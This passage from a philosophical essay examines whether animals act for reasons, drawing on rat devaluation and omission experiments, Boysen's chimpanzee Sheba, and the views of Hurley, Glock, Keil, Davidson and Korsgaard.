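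Rats behave similarly at the food magazine, the recess where their pellets arrive. Harris, Andrew and Kwok (2013), in *Magazine approach during a signal for food depends on Pavlovian, not instrumental, conditioning*, gave sixteen rats lights and sounds that announced food. A rat that put its head into the magazine before the signal ended lost the pellet. After weeks of training, the rats still went in more often during the signals than between them. One signal would have brought food every time if the rats had waited, but over the last ten days they got food on only 45% of those trials.

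This kind of response is *Pavlovian*, meaning that a signal for food triggers it whether or not it does the animal any good, as the bell made Pavlov's dogs salivate. An *instrumental* response is one the animal has learned because of its effects. Hurley slightly overstates the case in saying that a rat will go on approaching even when it loses the food by doing so. Rats under the omission rule enter the magazine less often than rats that get the same sequence of signals and pellets whatever they do. Harris and colleagues attribute this difference to competition from other responses, because the rule in effect rewards anything else the rat does during the signal. They still conclude that entering the magazine is largely or entirely Pavlovian.

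Hurley reports that rats press a lever less once pressing no longer gets them food, though they approach the food's usual place as much as before. Pressing, unlike approaching, therefore depends on its results. The devaluation test shows whether it also depends on how much the rat values those results.

### Why the rat has to taste the sugar again

In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then made them ill with lithium chloride injections after they ate the pellets. Other rats had the pellets and the illness at separate times. Both groups were then tested with a lever that produced nothing. If it had still delivered pellets, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Without pellets, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings sucrose and that sucrose is bad.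 The rats that had fallen ill after eating the pellets pressed less than the others.

An experiment by Balleine and Dickinson complicated the picture in 1991. They gave thirsty rats one session of pressing a lever for sucrose, followed by one injection. In the test, the rats kept pressing unless they had tasted sucrose again since the injection, but they visited the magazine less often whether or not they had tasted it again. So the devaluation immediately affected approach, which fails the omission test, but not lever pressing.

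Balleine and Dickinson favour an explanation that draws on John Garcia's work on taste aversion. The illness leaves a latent link between sucrose and sickness, but the rat has to drink sucrose again to discover that it finds it disgusting, and only then gives it a lower value as something to work for. Balleine and Dickinson call this *incentive learning*. Similarly, someone who was ill after a prawn curry might still want one a month later, order it, and discover at the first mouthful that they can't stand it. If sucrose had simply become a signal of coming illness, one pairing should have been enough to reduce the pressing without another taste.

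Hurley says that the rats must be reminded that they no longer like sugar, although in some sense they already knew. If incentive learning is the right explanation, this is a little unfair to the rats. The value that governs their pressing has not changed yet, so they are pursuing what they still want by a means that used to work. Heyes and Dickinson similarly warn that rats trained to press for sucrose when hungry do not adjust their pressing when they become thirsty, unless they have previously tasted the rewards while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this would wrongly conclude that the pressing has nothing to do with what the rats want.

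Animals don't always need to taste something for its value to them to change. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, an online essay, compares these findings with a study of rats that had learned to associate the appearance of a small stick with a squirt of salt water. When experimenters injected the rats with chemicals that induce a craving for salt, the rats almost immediately went to the stick and gnawed it, although no salt water came.

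Robert Rescorla's experiments seemed to show that even instrumental actions can change without a second taste of the food. His rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. After a single illness paired with one of the foods, they performed the action that had produced that food less often, without having tasted it again. But Rescorla's rats could put their heads straight into the food magazine, whereas Balleine and Dickinson's had to push open a panel first. Perhaps the results differed because of the number of steps between the action and the food.

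Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, tested this with sixteen thirsty rats. Half had to press a lever and then pull a chain, and half had to do the reverse. After fifteen sessions of working for water, they worked for a sugar solution for one half-hour session. Eight rats had their injection immediately afterwards and eight had it six hours later, a delay that had not reduced the sugar's value in earlier experiments. The next day, with no reward available, both groups performed the first action about equally often, but the rats injected immediately performed the second action significantly less than the others.

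In a second experiment, another sixteen rats all had the injection immediately. The next day, with the lever and chain out of reach, half received thirty small servings of the sugar solution and half received water. In the test a day later, the rats that had tasted the sugar performed the first action less than those that had tasted only water. The second action was equally rare in both groups. So the second action, the last step before the food, changes at once, as approach does, and the first action changes after another taste.

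Balleine and colleagues explain this by two processes. Close to the food, the sight of the lever or chain excites the rat because the rat associates it with sugar, and the illness removes that excitement immediately. Further from the food, the action depends on the value the rat learned by tasting. They also consider a single-process explanation, in which the earlier action is linked to fainter features of the sugar, and these become unpleasant only when the rat meets them together with the stronger ones. But evidence from brain lesions favours two processes. Damage to the shell of the rat's nucleus accumbens stops food signals from boosting instrumental actions but leaves the effect of devaluation intact, while damage to the core does the opposite.

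These results make Hurley's contrast between approaching and pressing less clear-cut. Whether a rat has to taste the devalued food again before its pressing changes depends on where the press comes in a sequence. Practice also affects whether pressing is sensitive to devaluation. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found that lever pressing was sensitive after eight days of a training schedule, but not after two or sixteen. We can't tell from the movement alone whether a rat is acting for a reason, just as we couldn't tell from watching someone drive to the office on a Sunday whether they meant to go there or were driving out of habit.

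In the best cases, a rat's lever press depends both on what pressing achieves and on what the result is worth. This is enough for Heyes and Dickinson, but means-end flexibility involves a little more. A flexible agent should also be able to find a new means to an old end or put an old means to a new use, and a box with one lever gives a rat little opportunity to do either. Hurley concludes only that flexibility can be partial. A response can be flexible about ends but rigid about means, or the other way round.

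### Good at one problem and lost in its twin

Suppose a monkey has seen that A dominates B and that B dominates C, but has never seen A and C together. She works out that A dominates C and uses this however it suits her, perhaps to choose an ally or to decide whom to avoid. Now suppose tree A has more fruit than tree B, and tree B more than tree C, but the same monkey can't work out that tree A has more than tree C. Evolution might have given her the ability to make transitive inferences about rank, because rank matters so much to monkeys, without giving her a general ability to make them.

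Hurley offers this monkey only as a possibility and says her argument needs no more than that. If there could be such a monkey, an animal could be flexible about means and ends without having conceptual ability, because the monkey could use her knowledge of rank for many purposes but couldn't apply the same pattern of inference to anything else. The evidence Hurley cites supports a weaker claim. Primates seem to make transitive inferences about rank from a young age in the wild, but need intensive training to make them about other things in the laboratory. Since the training works, they may find these other inferences harder rather than impossible.

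Chimpanzees may be another case. In one experiment, a helper watches someone hide food in one of two boxes and then leaves. The boxes are switched, and the helper, who doesn't know this, returns and points to the wrong one. Children over five choose the other box because they realise the helper is mistaken. Chimpanzees follow the helper. But when a low-ranking chimpanzee competes for food with a dominant one, it more often goes for food that its rival has not seen. Perhaps chimpanzees can take account of what others have seen when they compete but not when they cooperate. Hurley calls this speculation and notes a simpler explanation, which is that the low-ranking animal may have learned only that trying for food is pointless if that particular face was there when the food was put down.

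People also reason well in some contexts and badly in others. In Peter Wason's card task, people see four cards, marked D, F, 3 and 7, and must choose which to turn over to test the rule that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right answer is D and 7. At least nine people in ten get it wrong, including people with training in logic. When the rule has the form "if you take the benefit, you must meet the requirement", most people choose the right cards, apparently because they are looking for cheats.

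One might object that by this standard people lack conceptual ability too. Hurley replies that people have it but don't always use it, and that we know they have it because they talk. This is fair, but it means that her evidence that animals *lack* the ability is partly that they can't show it by talking. The fruit experiment doesn't rule out that a monkey that fails with fruit also has the ability but isn't using it. Hurley could concede this, because she wants to show that an animal wouldn't need conceptual ability to have reasons. An animal that turned out to have the ability would not be a counterexample to that claim.

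Hurley also doesn't insist on a particular point where concepts begin. She thinks it is only a difference in terminology to say that conceptual abilities come in degrees and that any animal that acts for a reason has some rudimentary ones. She agrees that an agent must be able to generalise a reason to some extent in order to have it.

### Sheba and the sweets

Hurley's most striking case is Sheba, a chimpanzee who worked with the psychologist Sarah Boysen. Sheba was shown two dishes of sweets. The dish she pointed to went to another chimpanzee, and she got the remaining one. She kept pointing to the larger helping, well above chance, and so kept getting the smaller. Boysen had previously taught her the numerals 1 to 4. When numerals replaced the sweets, Sheba immediately began to choose the smaller number, and so got the larger helping. When the sweets came back, she again pointed to the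 larger pile. A version without a second chimpanzee gave similar results, so rivalry was not the cause.

Hurley compares the sweets task to an omission test, in which animals approach food even when doing so makes them lose it. Pointing at food may be rather like approaching it. When numerals replace the sweets, Sheba does what gets her more. In Hurley's view, the symbols act as a scaffold that makes a reason available to her only while they are present.

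The rival explanation is that Sheba understood the rule but could not stop herself. James Russell's "windows task" is a close parallel. A child points to one of two boxes. The experimenter keeps any chocolate in that box, and the child gets whatever is in the other. Windows then let the child see where the chocolate is. Russell found that very young children, and autistic children, kept pointing at the chocolate even when there was no opponent to fool, which suggests they had difficulty stopping themselves rather than understanding other minds. Three-year-olds did better when they could use a pointer on a dial instead of a finger. Another group failed to replicate the original result and found that three-year-olds could manage the task.

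To separate the two explanations, Hurley looks at trials in which one dish held sweets and the other a numeral. If the trouble is self-control, these trials should be especially hard, because a numeral has no appeal next to a sweet. Three of the five chimpanzees in one experiment did as well on these trials as with two numerals. The other two performed at chance, one because it always chose the sweets and the other because it always chose the numeral. Hurley takes this to favour the scaffold explanation, but notes that later work with mixed pairs had different results. She also notes that replacing the sweets with rocks did not help much. Rocks are not tempting, so a lack of self-control would not seem to explain this, though a defender of the self-control explanation could answer that chimpanzees find it hard not to reach for the bigger pile of anything.

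The experiments don't settle which explanation is right, nor does Hurley claim they do. She uses them to illustrate what a reason bound to one context would look like and what would count as evidence for it. The choice between the explanations matters less than it may seem to whether Sheba acts for reasons, since both allow that she chooses the smaller numeral in order to get more sweets. They differ over whether she loses that reason when real sweets are in front of her, which would make it context-bound, or still has it but can't act on it, more like someone on a diet in front of a cake.

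Sheba is weak evidence about animals without language, however, because people had taught her symbols. Other chimpanzees in Boysen's group who had learned tokens for "same" and "different" could then match pairs of objects by whether the two objects in each pair were alike, without the extensive training that chimpanzees lacking such tokens had needed. A lingualist could say that these animals reason well to the extent that they have acquired a little of what language provides. Hurley would accept part of this, since she thinks that language connects the islands in human beings. But the rats, which have no numerals, still press less for sugar that has made them ill, once they have tasted it again.

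### What it takes to make a mistake

A thermostat has a simple kind of flexibility. It uses different means to the same end, turning the heating on in a cold room and off in a warm one, and the same switch serves a new target when the dial is reset. But Hurley denies that it acts for reasons, because it can't make a mistake. Suppose the dial is at twenty degrees and the room settles at seventeen. We say that the thermostat has gone wrong because we wanted twenty. But its own dispositions are those of a device that keeps rooms at seventeen, and nothing in them makes this a failure to reach twenty rather than a success in reaching seventeen.

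An agent's own reason requires this distinction between using the wrong means to one end and using the right means to a different end. Hurley thinks two additions could provide it. The first is internal complexity. A control system can learn to predict the results of its own output, so it doesn't have to wait for them. It can also make these predictions without acting, which lets it compare the results of different actions. One control system can set the target for another. These refinements allow for a kind of error, such as a failed prediction that the system has to correct, but Hurley regards these errors as local technical faults, not yet as mistakes by the animal.

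The second addition is the animal's evolutionary history, which lies outside the animal itself. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, Hurley holds that evolution gives animals' parts and capacities functions, so what they do can differ from what they are supposed to do. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, so a heart that only flutters is failing. Hurley suggests that an animal with this kind of history and sufficiently complex control can be wrong about the means to its ends. On this view, its reasons are its own even though they depend partly on facts outside it.

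Thermostats have functions too, which their makers gave them, so having a function can't be enough. Much then depends on how complex the control has to be, and Hurley sets no threshold. Lever pressing raises another difficulty, because no ancestor of the laboratory rat ever pressed a lever for sugar. If evolution is what makes it a mistake to keep pressing a lever that no longer delivers sugar, the function must belong to something more general, such as the rat's capacity to learn what gets it food. That seems workable, but Heyes and Dickinson warn against confusing an animal's rationality with the success of the evolutionary process that produced it. Natural selection can make an unthinking response look sensible in normal surroundings, which is why they test animals in abnormal ones. Evolution may determine what counts as failure for the rat, but we still need the experiments to learn whether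 the rat adjusts its means to its ends.

Hurley admits that her case is "less than conclusive" and that she has no knockdown argument against someone who denies that animals can make mistakes in the relevant sense. Her main defence is that having concepts would not explain how mistakes are possible either. Saul Kripke, developing an argument of Wittgenstein's, asked what makes it true that someone is following one rule badly and not another rule well. Hurley adapts the puzzle to her monkey. Suppose that a creature with full conceptual ability makes transitive inferences about rank but fails to make one about fruit. It may have misapplied the rule of transitivity, or it may have correctly applied the rule of "stransitivity", which calls for such inferences only in social matters. Its having concepts doesn't settle which rule it was following, so if the possibility of error is a mystery for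 animals, it is as much a mystery for people.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that general powers of inference explain how error is possible. It works less well against Brandom, who thinks the standard comes from commitments, because a monkey has undertaken none. Hurley and Brandom agree that the standard must come partly from outside the creature, but disagree about whether a natural history can provide it or only a social practice can. Hurley also requires less of an animal than Davidson did, because she thinks it must be able to be wrong but doesn't have to grasp that it might be.

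### The whole animal and its brain

Hurley holds that reasons belong to the whole animal. The rat presses the lever to get sugar, but no part of its brain wants sugar or has a reason for anything. She distinguishes the *animal level*, where we make sense of an animal's actions through its goals and perceptions, from the *subanimal level*, where we describe the mechanisms that make those actions possible. Both levels are real, and scientists can study them.

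She also denies that the two levels must have the same structure. It can be true that a rat wants sugar and perceives that the lever delivers it even if its brain doesn't have one part for the want and another for the perception, joined as the words are joined. Complex systems often change smoothly at one level and abruptly at another. In Hurley's view, an animal's rationality would not be threatened if the network that produces its behaviour turned out to be a "reliable but interpretatively inscrutable bowl of spaghetti", and she says the same of people. The lesion studies in rats are therefore compatible with saying that the rat pressed the lever for sugar, and they help to explain how a rat can do such a thing.

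There are still limits on when we can attribute reasons to an animal. The omission and devaluation tests apply to the whole animal, since they show how its behaviour would change if the facts or its wants were different. A creature that failed them in every context would not have reasons, however elegant its brain was.

### Whether wants and perceptions are the right terms

The 2003 paper drew commentaries from two philosophers of biology, Kim Sterelny and Peter Godfrey-Smith. Both are uneasy about *folk psychology*, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they want, believe and intend. Sterelny, in *Charting control-space*, agrees that animals are neither full reasoners nor bundles of reflexes, and that the ways of controlling behaviour in between are worth mapping. He doubts that folk psychology can describe them. If its main purpose is to help people understand one another,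 act together and assign moral and legal responsibility, it is no use for animals, because these needs do not arise with them. If it is instead a theory of how minds work inside, it may not be a good theory even of human minds, in which case there is little reason to expect it to fit animal minds.

Godfrey-Smith (2003), in *Folk Psychology Under Stress*, raises a related worry. The framework that Hurley applies to animals is a philosophically refined version of folk psychology, and philosophers disagree about what folk psychology is, in particular about how far words like "want" and "believe" are meant to pick out parts of the mind's causal organisation. It is hard to know what someone means by saying that a chimpanzee has a reason until we know how far this is a claim about that organisation.

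Hurley replies to the first half of Sterelny's dilemma that interpreting animals has always been useful, though city dwellers may forget this. Many people through history have coordinated their lives with animals far more than with human strangers from distant cultures. A sheepdog is probably not working out what the shepherd believes, but the shepherd still does better by asking what the dog is after. Hurley also thinks we have reasons to interpret others besides usefulness. We want to understand people in history books, whom we will never meet or coordinate with, and she sees no reason why this curiosity should stop at our own species. She concedes that a visitor from Alpha Centauri might not share it, and that she has no argument that would persuade the visitor to.

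Hurley answers the second half, and Godfrey-Smith, by separating the level of folk psychology from the level of brain architecture. Folk psychology can be true of people without mirroring the architecture of their brains, so its failure to mirror a rat's brain is no objection to using it for rats. The content of an interpretation may depend partly on our own framework of concepts, but Hurley thinks the same is true of many genuine facts, including facts about human minds.

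The appeal to usefulness and curiosity is not enough by itself, because people once found it natural to interpret the stars and the weather too. Hurley herself tells a story in which our ancestors, having learned to read minds, saw them everywhere. She therefore needs a way to distinguish a dog from a thundercloud. Heyes and Dickinson provide one, and they insist on it because they think folk psychology is so resistant to disproof that the practical challenge is to stop applying it where it doesn't belong, as with a sunflower that turns to the sun. With their tests added, Hurley can say that it is right to attribute a want when behaviour changes as that want would make it change.

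The details of the rat experiments make Sterelny's doubt harder to dismiss. When a rat has been ill after sugar and has not tasted any since, its visits to the magazine suggest that it no longer wants sugar, but its work on the first step of the sequence suggests that it still does. The question whether it *really* wants sugar has no good answer, and the two processes that Balleine and colleagues describe predict its behaviour better than the word "want" does. Hurley expected to make only patchy sense of animals, and could point out that the person who orders the prawn curry and then pushes the plate away is no easier to describe. Still, Sterelny's position is stronger for the rats in this experiment. Folk psychology is more useful for an animal with several ways to reach its goal, because "it wants the food" can then explain many different movements that would otherwise each need their own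 explanation.

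## Glock's case that animals act on facts

Glock's argument, unlike Hurley's, depends on what kind of thing an animal's reason is. He holds that reasons for action are mostly facts about the world, so an animal can act on them by being aware of its surroundings, without being aware of its own mind. He argued for this in "Can Animals Act for Reasons?" (2009) and again in *Agency, Intelligence and Reasons in Animals* (2019), where he calls his case "bottom-up". He starts with what a living thing needs to behave at all and adds conditions until he reaches what it needs to act for a reason.

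### From behaviour to action

Behaviour, in Glock's sense, is activity that serves a creature's needs under the guidance of perception. A heat-seeking missile has no needs, so it doesn't behave, though it is harder to say whether a language model has needs or goals of its own. Plants need light and water and grow towards both, but Glock says that they only process information. In *Wittgenstein and Beyond* (2023), a volume of essays on Glock's work edited by Pfisterer, Rathgeb and Schmidt, Helen Steward argues that his way of distinguishing behaviour from processing information does not justify excluding plants, and that he may even have to count some of them as agents. If she is right, Glock has drawn the lower boundary of behaviour in the wrong place, but this doesn't undermine his claims about chimpanzees.

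Niederl (2021), in *Practical Animal Reasoning*, sets out the two further conditions that turn behaviour into action. The first is that the animal can respond to the same stimulus in different ways, depending on what it has learned. A dog that used to attack every stranger can learn to let the postman pass, although the postman looks the same. The second is that the animal's beliefs and desires can vary separately, and that what it does depends on both.

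Niederl's example of failure is the leopard frog. As philosophers describe it, the frog snaps its tongue at any dark speck it sees, whether or not the speck is a fly and whether or not the frog is hungry. The same stimulus always produces the same response. We also can't separate what the frog believes from what it wants, because its behaviour fits "there's a fly" and "snap there" equally well as descriptions of its inner state. Ruth Millikan calls such states *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books, because they describe the world and direct behaviour at the same time. A real frog that stopped snapping when it was full would do slightly better, because its response wouldn't depend on the stimulus alone.

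A chimpanzee that uses one kind of tool to get ants and another to get termites passes this test. Which tool it picks up depends on what it sees, which insects it wants, and whether it can tell which tool will get them. A pig that looks for a mud puddle only when it wants to wallow passes in a similar way. A sceptic could still say that the sight of a termite mound triggers reaching for the termite tool, just as a speck triggers a frog's tongue. We could test this by devaluation, letting the chimpanzee eat termites until it was sick of them and then showing it the mound again. If it now ignored the termite tool but still picked up the ant tool when it saw ants, its choice would depend on what it wanted as well as on what it saw.

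Glock needs the second condition because simple conditioning can satisfy the first. The pigeon that pecked at a signal for food kept changing its response to the signal, but never because of what pecking achieved. Keil adds that Glock, who usually stresses that animals and people differ only in degree, here draws a line of his own. Dogs and crows are flexible enough to meet the second condition, and fruit flies presumably are not. There will be borderline cases in between, but they don't count against the clear ones.

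### Four senses of rationality

Someone could accept that the chimpanzee acts and still ask whether it acts rationally. Niederl lists four meanings of rationality that Glock distinguishes: the capacity to get as much as possible of what one wants, responsiveness to reasons, the ability to reason by drawing inferences and avoiding inconsistencies, and the ability to justify one's actions and beliefs to others.

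Glock considers four senses of rationality and chooses responsiveness to reasons. Getting as much as possible of what one wants is a standard for judging creatures that can already act rationally, so we can't use it to identify those creatures. A man who bets his rent on a horse does badly by this standard, but we don't conclude that he is no more capable of rational action than a frog. Glock sets aside the ability to reason because it seems to require some language. He rejects justification to others because requiring it would beg the question by excluding animals from the start. He prefers responsiveness to reasons because it captures something that all four senses share, and that rationality also shares with intelligence. An intelligent animal can deal with new problems as well as familiar ones, learn from past solutions, and adapt them to other situations.

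The charge that arguments for lingualism beg the question is weaker than it looks. Brandom holds that nobody can respond to reasons without being able to take part in the practice of justifying, so he isn't merely preferring one sense to another. Keil objects that Glock's definition of lingualism makes every argument for it beg the question. In any case, a definition that includes animals from the start would prove no more than one that excludes them. Glock still has to show that an animal's flexible choices involve reasons, which he tries to do by appealing to goals.

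### Acting to reach a goal

Suppose a dog can chase either a cat or a tennis ball. It has learned that people scold it for chasing the cat and that the ball is just as much fun, so it chases the ball. On Glock's view, the rational thing for a creature to do is to pursue whichever of its adopted goals it most wants to pursue. These goals can be simple. The dog has two and has chosen between them based on experience, so it acts rationally when it chases the ball.

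Glock then argues that acting to reach a goal of one's own is acting for a reason. Glock and Schmidt (2021), in *Pluralism about practical reasons and reason explanations*, support this with the way we explain what people do. If we ask why someone is running to the bus stop, the usual answer is "to catch the bus". If we ask what the runner's reason is, "catching the bus" is just as natural an answer. Glock and Schmidt allow that a person may do something intentionally for no reason, if "intentionally" means only that the person controls the movement, as when someone drums their fingers on a table. But a person who does one thing in order to do another has a reason, namely the other thing.

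This is good evidence about how we talk about people. It applies to the dog only if the dog chases the ball in order to catch it, in the same sense that the runner runs to catch the bus. The flexibility that Glock requires for action gives us some reason to think it does, because a dog that can give up the cat for the ball isn't just reacting to whatever moves.

Goals are an odd kind of reason if reasons are facts. When a climber sets out for the top of the Matterhorn, it is not yet a fact that the climber has reached the top, and if it were, there would be no point in setting out. It is a fact that the climber *has* this goal, but having the goal is not what the climber is trying to achieve. Glock and Schmidt conclude that there are at least two kinds of motivating reason: goals, and the facts, or supposed facts, on which people act. The dog at the garden gate could act for both kinds, going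 round to the back because the gate is shut and in order to get into the garden. Neither reason is a state of the dog's mind, since even the goal is something outside the mind that the dog is trying to bring about.

### Why it matters that reasons are facts

The fact view is the most important step in Glock's argument. If a woman takes an umbrella because it is raining, she can be aware of her reason by noticing the rain, without also noticing her belief about it. In the same way, the dog has to be aware of the gate but not of its belief about the gate. If reasons were mental states, a creature acting in the light of its reasons would seem to need some awareness of its own mind, and it is doubtful whether dogs have that. In a passage Keil quotes, Glock says that the fact view "removes an important obstacle" to holding that animals act for reasons.

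A follower of Davidson could reply that this obstacle never existed. In Davidson's theory, a belief and a want can be the reason for an action even while the agent is thinking about something else. A man who puts the kettle on wants tea and believes that he needs boiling water, but he may be thinking about his tax return. A dog could likewise have a reason without being aware of its own mind, provided that it had beliefs. Davidson ruled the dog out with a separate argument that believers need the concept of belief. The fact view doesn't refute that argument, and Glock can't avoid it, because his own account of action requires animals to have beliefs. He therefore has to show on other grounds that Davidson was wrong about belief, and he tries to do so.

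The fact view is more useful against philosophers who say that agents must act *in the light of* their reasons, and so must in some way be aware of them. If reasons are facts, the dog can be aware of its reason just by seeing that the gate is shut.

### The dog that gets it wrong

Malcolm's dog barks up the oak while the cat is in the maple. Like Jess when her operation has been put off, the dog has no fact to act on. But it behaves exactly as it would if the cat were in the oak, and it would be strange if its having a reason depended on whether the cat had swerved at the last moment.

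Glock answers, much as Dancy does, that a motivating reason can be a *potential fact*, a state of affairs that may or may not obtain. Glock and Schmidt illustrate this with an example of Derek Parfit's. A hotel guest sees smoke under the door, reasonably but wrongly concludes that there is a fire, and jumps out of the window. Alvarez would say that the guest acted on a merely apparent reason. For Glock, the guest's reason for jumping was that there was a fire, which could have been a fact but wasn't. On the same account, the dog's reason for barking is that the cat is up the oak.

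This answer places the dog's reason outside its mind, and it gives the same account whether the dog is right or wrong. But the animal was supposed to need only awareness of its surroundings, and the dog can't become aware of a cat in the oak if there isn't one there. There is no squirrel in the oak either. The dog barks because of the cat, not a squirrel, since it *takes* the cat to be up there. So we have to mention how things seem to the dog. Glock accepts this, and says that an agent A acts in the light of the facts "as A sees them". His main point survives, because the dog can take the cat to be up the oak, rightly or wrongly, without being aware that it does so. But it is now harder to see how Glock's view differs from Davidson's.

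Keil argues that Glock's and Davidson's views of reasons are nearly the same. The word "belief" can mean either the state of believing something or what someone believes. Glock takes Davidson to hold that reasons are states of believing and wanting, which Keil considers an uncharitable reading. For Davidson, the mental event causes the action, but the *content* of the belief, for example that it is raining, makes sense of it. Glock likewise says that reasons are what the agent believes or wants. Keil also thinks Glock's view gets no support from people saying "because it's raining" and not "because I believe it's raining". Anyone who sincerely gives the shorter answer believes that it is raining, so they don't need to mention the belief.

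Keil seems to be largely right about this, at least once Glock allows potential facts. Glock and Schmidt themselves say that if I punch Peter because he betrayed me, the betrayal is what motivates me, although my knowing about it may explain the punch. A Davidsonian could say something very similar. If the two theories converge, Glock loses an advantage over Davidson, but this does little to weaken the case that dogs act for reasons, because neither theory of what reasons are, read charitably, requires an agent to be aware of its own beliefs.

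### When a fact becomes someone's reason

Keil's more serious objection applies to both theories. Glock starts from simple behaviour, but Keil starts from people because they are the clearest examples of creatures that act for reasons. He would have us ask how similar to them another animal would have to be. He thinks the practice of giving reasons matters most in the human case. Calling the rain a reason relates it to something it is a reason *for*, much as calling an event a cause relates it to an effect. Facts exist whether or not anyone cites them, but "reasons only come into existence by being adopted as reasons".

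Keil argues that animals can't adopt reasons because they can't represent anything as counting for or against an action. We can see from the shut gate that the dog's detour makes sense, but it doesn't follow that the dog can. Keil grants that animals act in an undemanding sense, but he compares this to saying that a car's navigation system knows things, which is also true if we stop requiring knowledge to involve justified true beliefs. Glock can reply that the navigation system has no needs, and so doesn't meet even Glock's condition for behaviour.

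Keil also finds support in Glock's own words. Glock wrote in 2009 that what counts is a capacity, "for instance, the ability to justify her beliefs and actions", rather than a conscious process of reasoning. No animal can justify its actions by giving reasons. Glock could say that this was only one example, but it was an unfortunate choice, since his later paper rejects justification to others as a test of rationality.

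Keil's claim is hard to believe if it is about normative reasons. A sleeping guest in a burning hotel has a reason to get out, even if nobody has noticed the fire. Keil (2021), in *Können nichtmenschliche Tiere handeln?* ("Can non-human animals act?"), makes a more cautious claim. He writes that without creatures that can give reasons, there would still be facts, but the question of which actions they favour would not arise. But that question could have an answer even if nobody asked it, since forest fires gave deer good reason to run long before any creature could give reasons.

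The objection is stronger as a claim about motivating reasons. The shut gate is the dog's reason only if the dog does something because of it, and Keil is right that this takes more than the fact itself. He and Glock disagree about what else is needed. If adopting a fact as a reason means citing it to others, the dog can't do it, but Keil would be assuming that reasons require language without arguing for it. If it means letting the fact guide a choice between several options, a flexible enough dog can do it. Keil might also mean that the agent must take the fact to count in favour of the action, whether or not it can say so. Glock doesn't claim that animals do this, and Alvarez doubts that we need to credit them even with awareness of facts.

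Keil later put a similar question to Ralf Stoecker, who argues that only human beings act in the strict sense, because only they can account to one another for what they do. Keil finds Stoecker's account of how acting and giving reasons are connected in human life interesting, but sees no argument that this connection is part of the concept of action. He thinks it more plausible that the ability to act comes in degrees. Keil could still say that only speakers act *for reasons*, but he would then need the same kind of argument about reasons that he found missing in Stoecker's account of action.

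### The regress reply

Glock anticipated an objection like Keil's. A lingualist may say that one can act in the light of reasons only if one can reflect on them, for instance by weighing one against another. On this view, reflecting on reasons means thinking of them *as* reasons, which requires the concept of a reason. Only speakers have that concept, so animals can't act in the light of reasons.

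Glock accepts much of this, including the connection with language. He thinks small children partially grasp the concept of a reason once they can answer "Why?" with "Because...", and that people's ability to reflect on reasons depends on how much language they have. But he denies that acting in the light of reasons requires the ability to reflect on them. He argues that nobody could learn to reflect on their own reasons without already having some, so if having reasons also required the ability to reflect on them, nobody could ever start. In Niederl's account, the demand that reflection come first leads to an infinite regress.

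This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that reflection has to come first, but it works less well against the view that people learn to act for reasons and to reflect on them together. Nobody can think about their own chess moves before they have made any, but it doesn't follow that they were making chess moves before they learned chess. A child can learn how to move the bishop and how to think about moving it in the same afternoon. Glock objects that this view can't adequately describe the stages between an infant, who can neither act for reasons nor reflect on them, and an adult, who can do both. Keil answers that Glock has no better way of describing those stages.

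The reply also depends on what "having reasons" means. A baby crawling towards a hot stove has a normative reason to stop. Years later, the same person can reflect on that reason, but this doesn't show that the baby acted for any reason at the time. Children may also learn about reasons from the ones other people give them before they think about their own, since parents often tell them why they should or shouldn't do things. Glock could then ask how the first people to give reasons learned to do it, since nobody had given any to them. His point is more convincing here, because it is hard to see how anyone could have started asking "Why did you do that?" unless people were already doing things for which there was an answer.

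Even this would show only that the ancestors of speakers acted for reasons before they could reflect on them. It wouldn't follow that a dog acts for reasons, since a dog will never learn to answer "Why?". The reply removes one argument against the view that dogs act for reasons, but the case for that view still depends on whether a dog's choices change with what it perceives and wants.

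## Acting on a reason and recognising it as a reason

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in the tradition of Kant, holds that a dog might not have reasons in the full sense even if its choices change with what it perceives and wants. She thinks animals lack the ability to ask whether the thing that moves them is a good reason to act. Korsgaard (2011), in *Interacting with Animals*, traces their minds back about 600 million years, when some living things began to be aware of their surroundings. This awareness would have been useless to them without attraction and aversion, which made things good or bad from an animal's own point of view. Korsgaard argues that we still have duties to animals because things can be good or bad for them in this way.

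### Judging one's own grounds

Korsgaard, in *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights*, follows Kant in separating rationality from intelligence. An intelligent animal learns new connections and uses them, while a rational one can also reflect on the reasons for its beliefs and actions and decide whether they are good. As Kohler (2021) explains Korsgaard's view, an animal can choose between hiding places but has no control over what makes them worth choosing. A fox chased by hounds may prefer a drain to a hedge because it has learned that hounds don't fit in drains. The hounds' approach is the fox's *ground* for hiding, meaning what it acts on, but the fox can't ask whether this ground is a good one.

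Glock's dog, which gives up the cat for the tennis ball, looks like a counterexample because it seems to choose between ends as well as means. Korsgaard could reply that the dog is drawn to both and goes after the one that draws it more. Jess is hungry the night before her operation, and her hunger inclines her to eat, but she can ask whether it is a good enough reason to eat that night and decide that it isn't. On Korsgaard's view, an equally hungry dog due for surgery can't ask that question, so somebody has to keep food away from it.

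In a passage that Godfrey-Smith (2021) quotes in *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard says that we are conscious of our motives in a way that prevents us from acting without endorsing them. This seems too strong, since someone watching television may finish a bag of crisps without endorsing their motive for eating them. The claim is more plausible if it is about what people can do, since anyone who notices that they are eating crisps can stop and consider whether to have another.

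People can also do something because they think they ought to. Korsgaard (2010), in *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, calls this *normative self-government* and says it concerns the form of moral motivation, not merely its content. A chimpanzee that helps another may want just what a kind person would want, but on Korsgaard's view it isn't motivated by the thought that it ought to help.

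In John McDowell's example, an animal runs from danger. The danger is a reason to run, and the animal responds to it. According to McDowell, to respond to it *as* a reason, the animal would have to be able to step back from its inclination to run and ask whether the danger is, here and now, a sufficient reason for running. This means thinking of the danger and the running separately and asking whether one supports the other, which McDowell holds only a creature with concepts can do.

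Both friends and critics of McDowell have assumed that if human awareness is conceptual throughout, as he believes, then animals have no minds. Crary (2012), in *Dogs and Concepts*, challenges this assumption. We can accept what McDowell says about stepping back without concluding that animals have no minds. The fleeing animal can see the danger and want to get away from it, even if it can't consider whether it should.

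### Adding reason or transforming the animal

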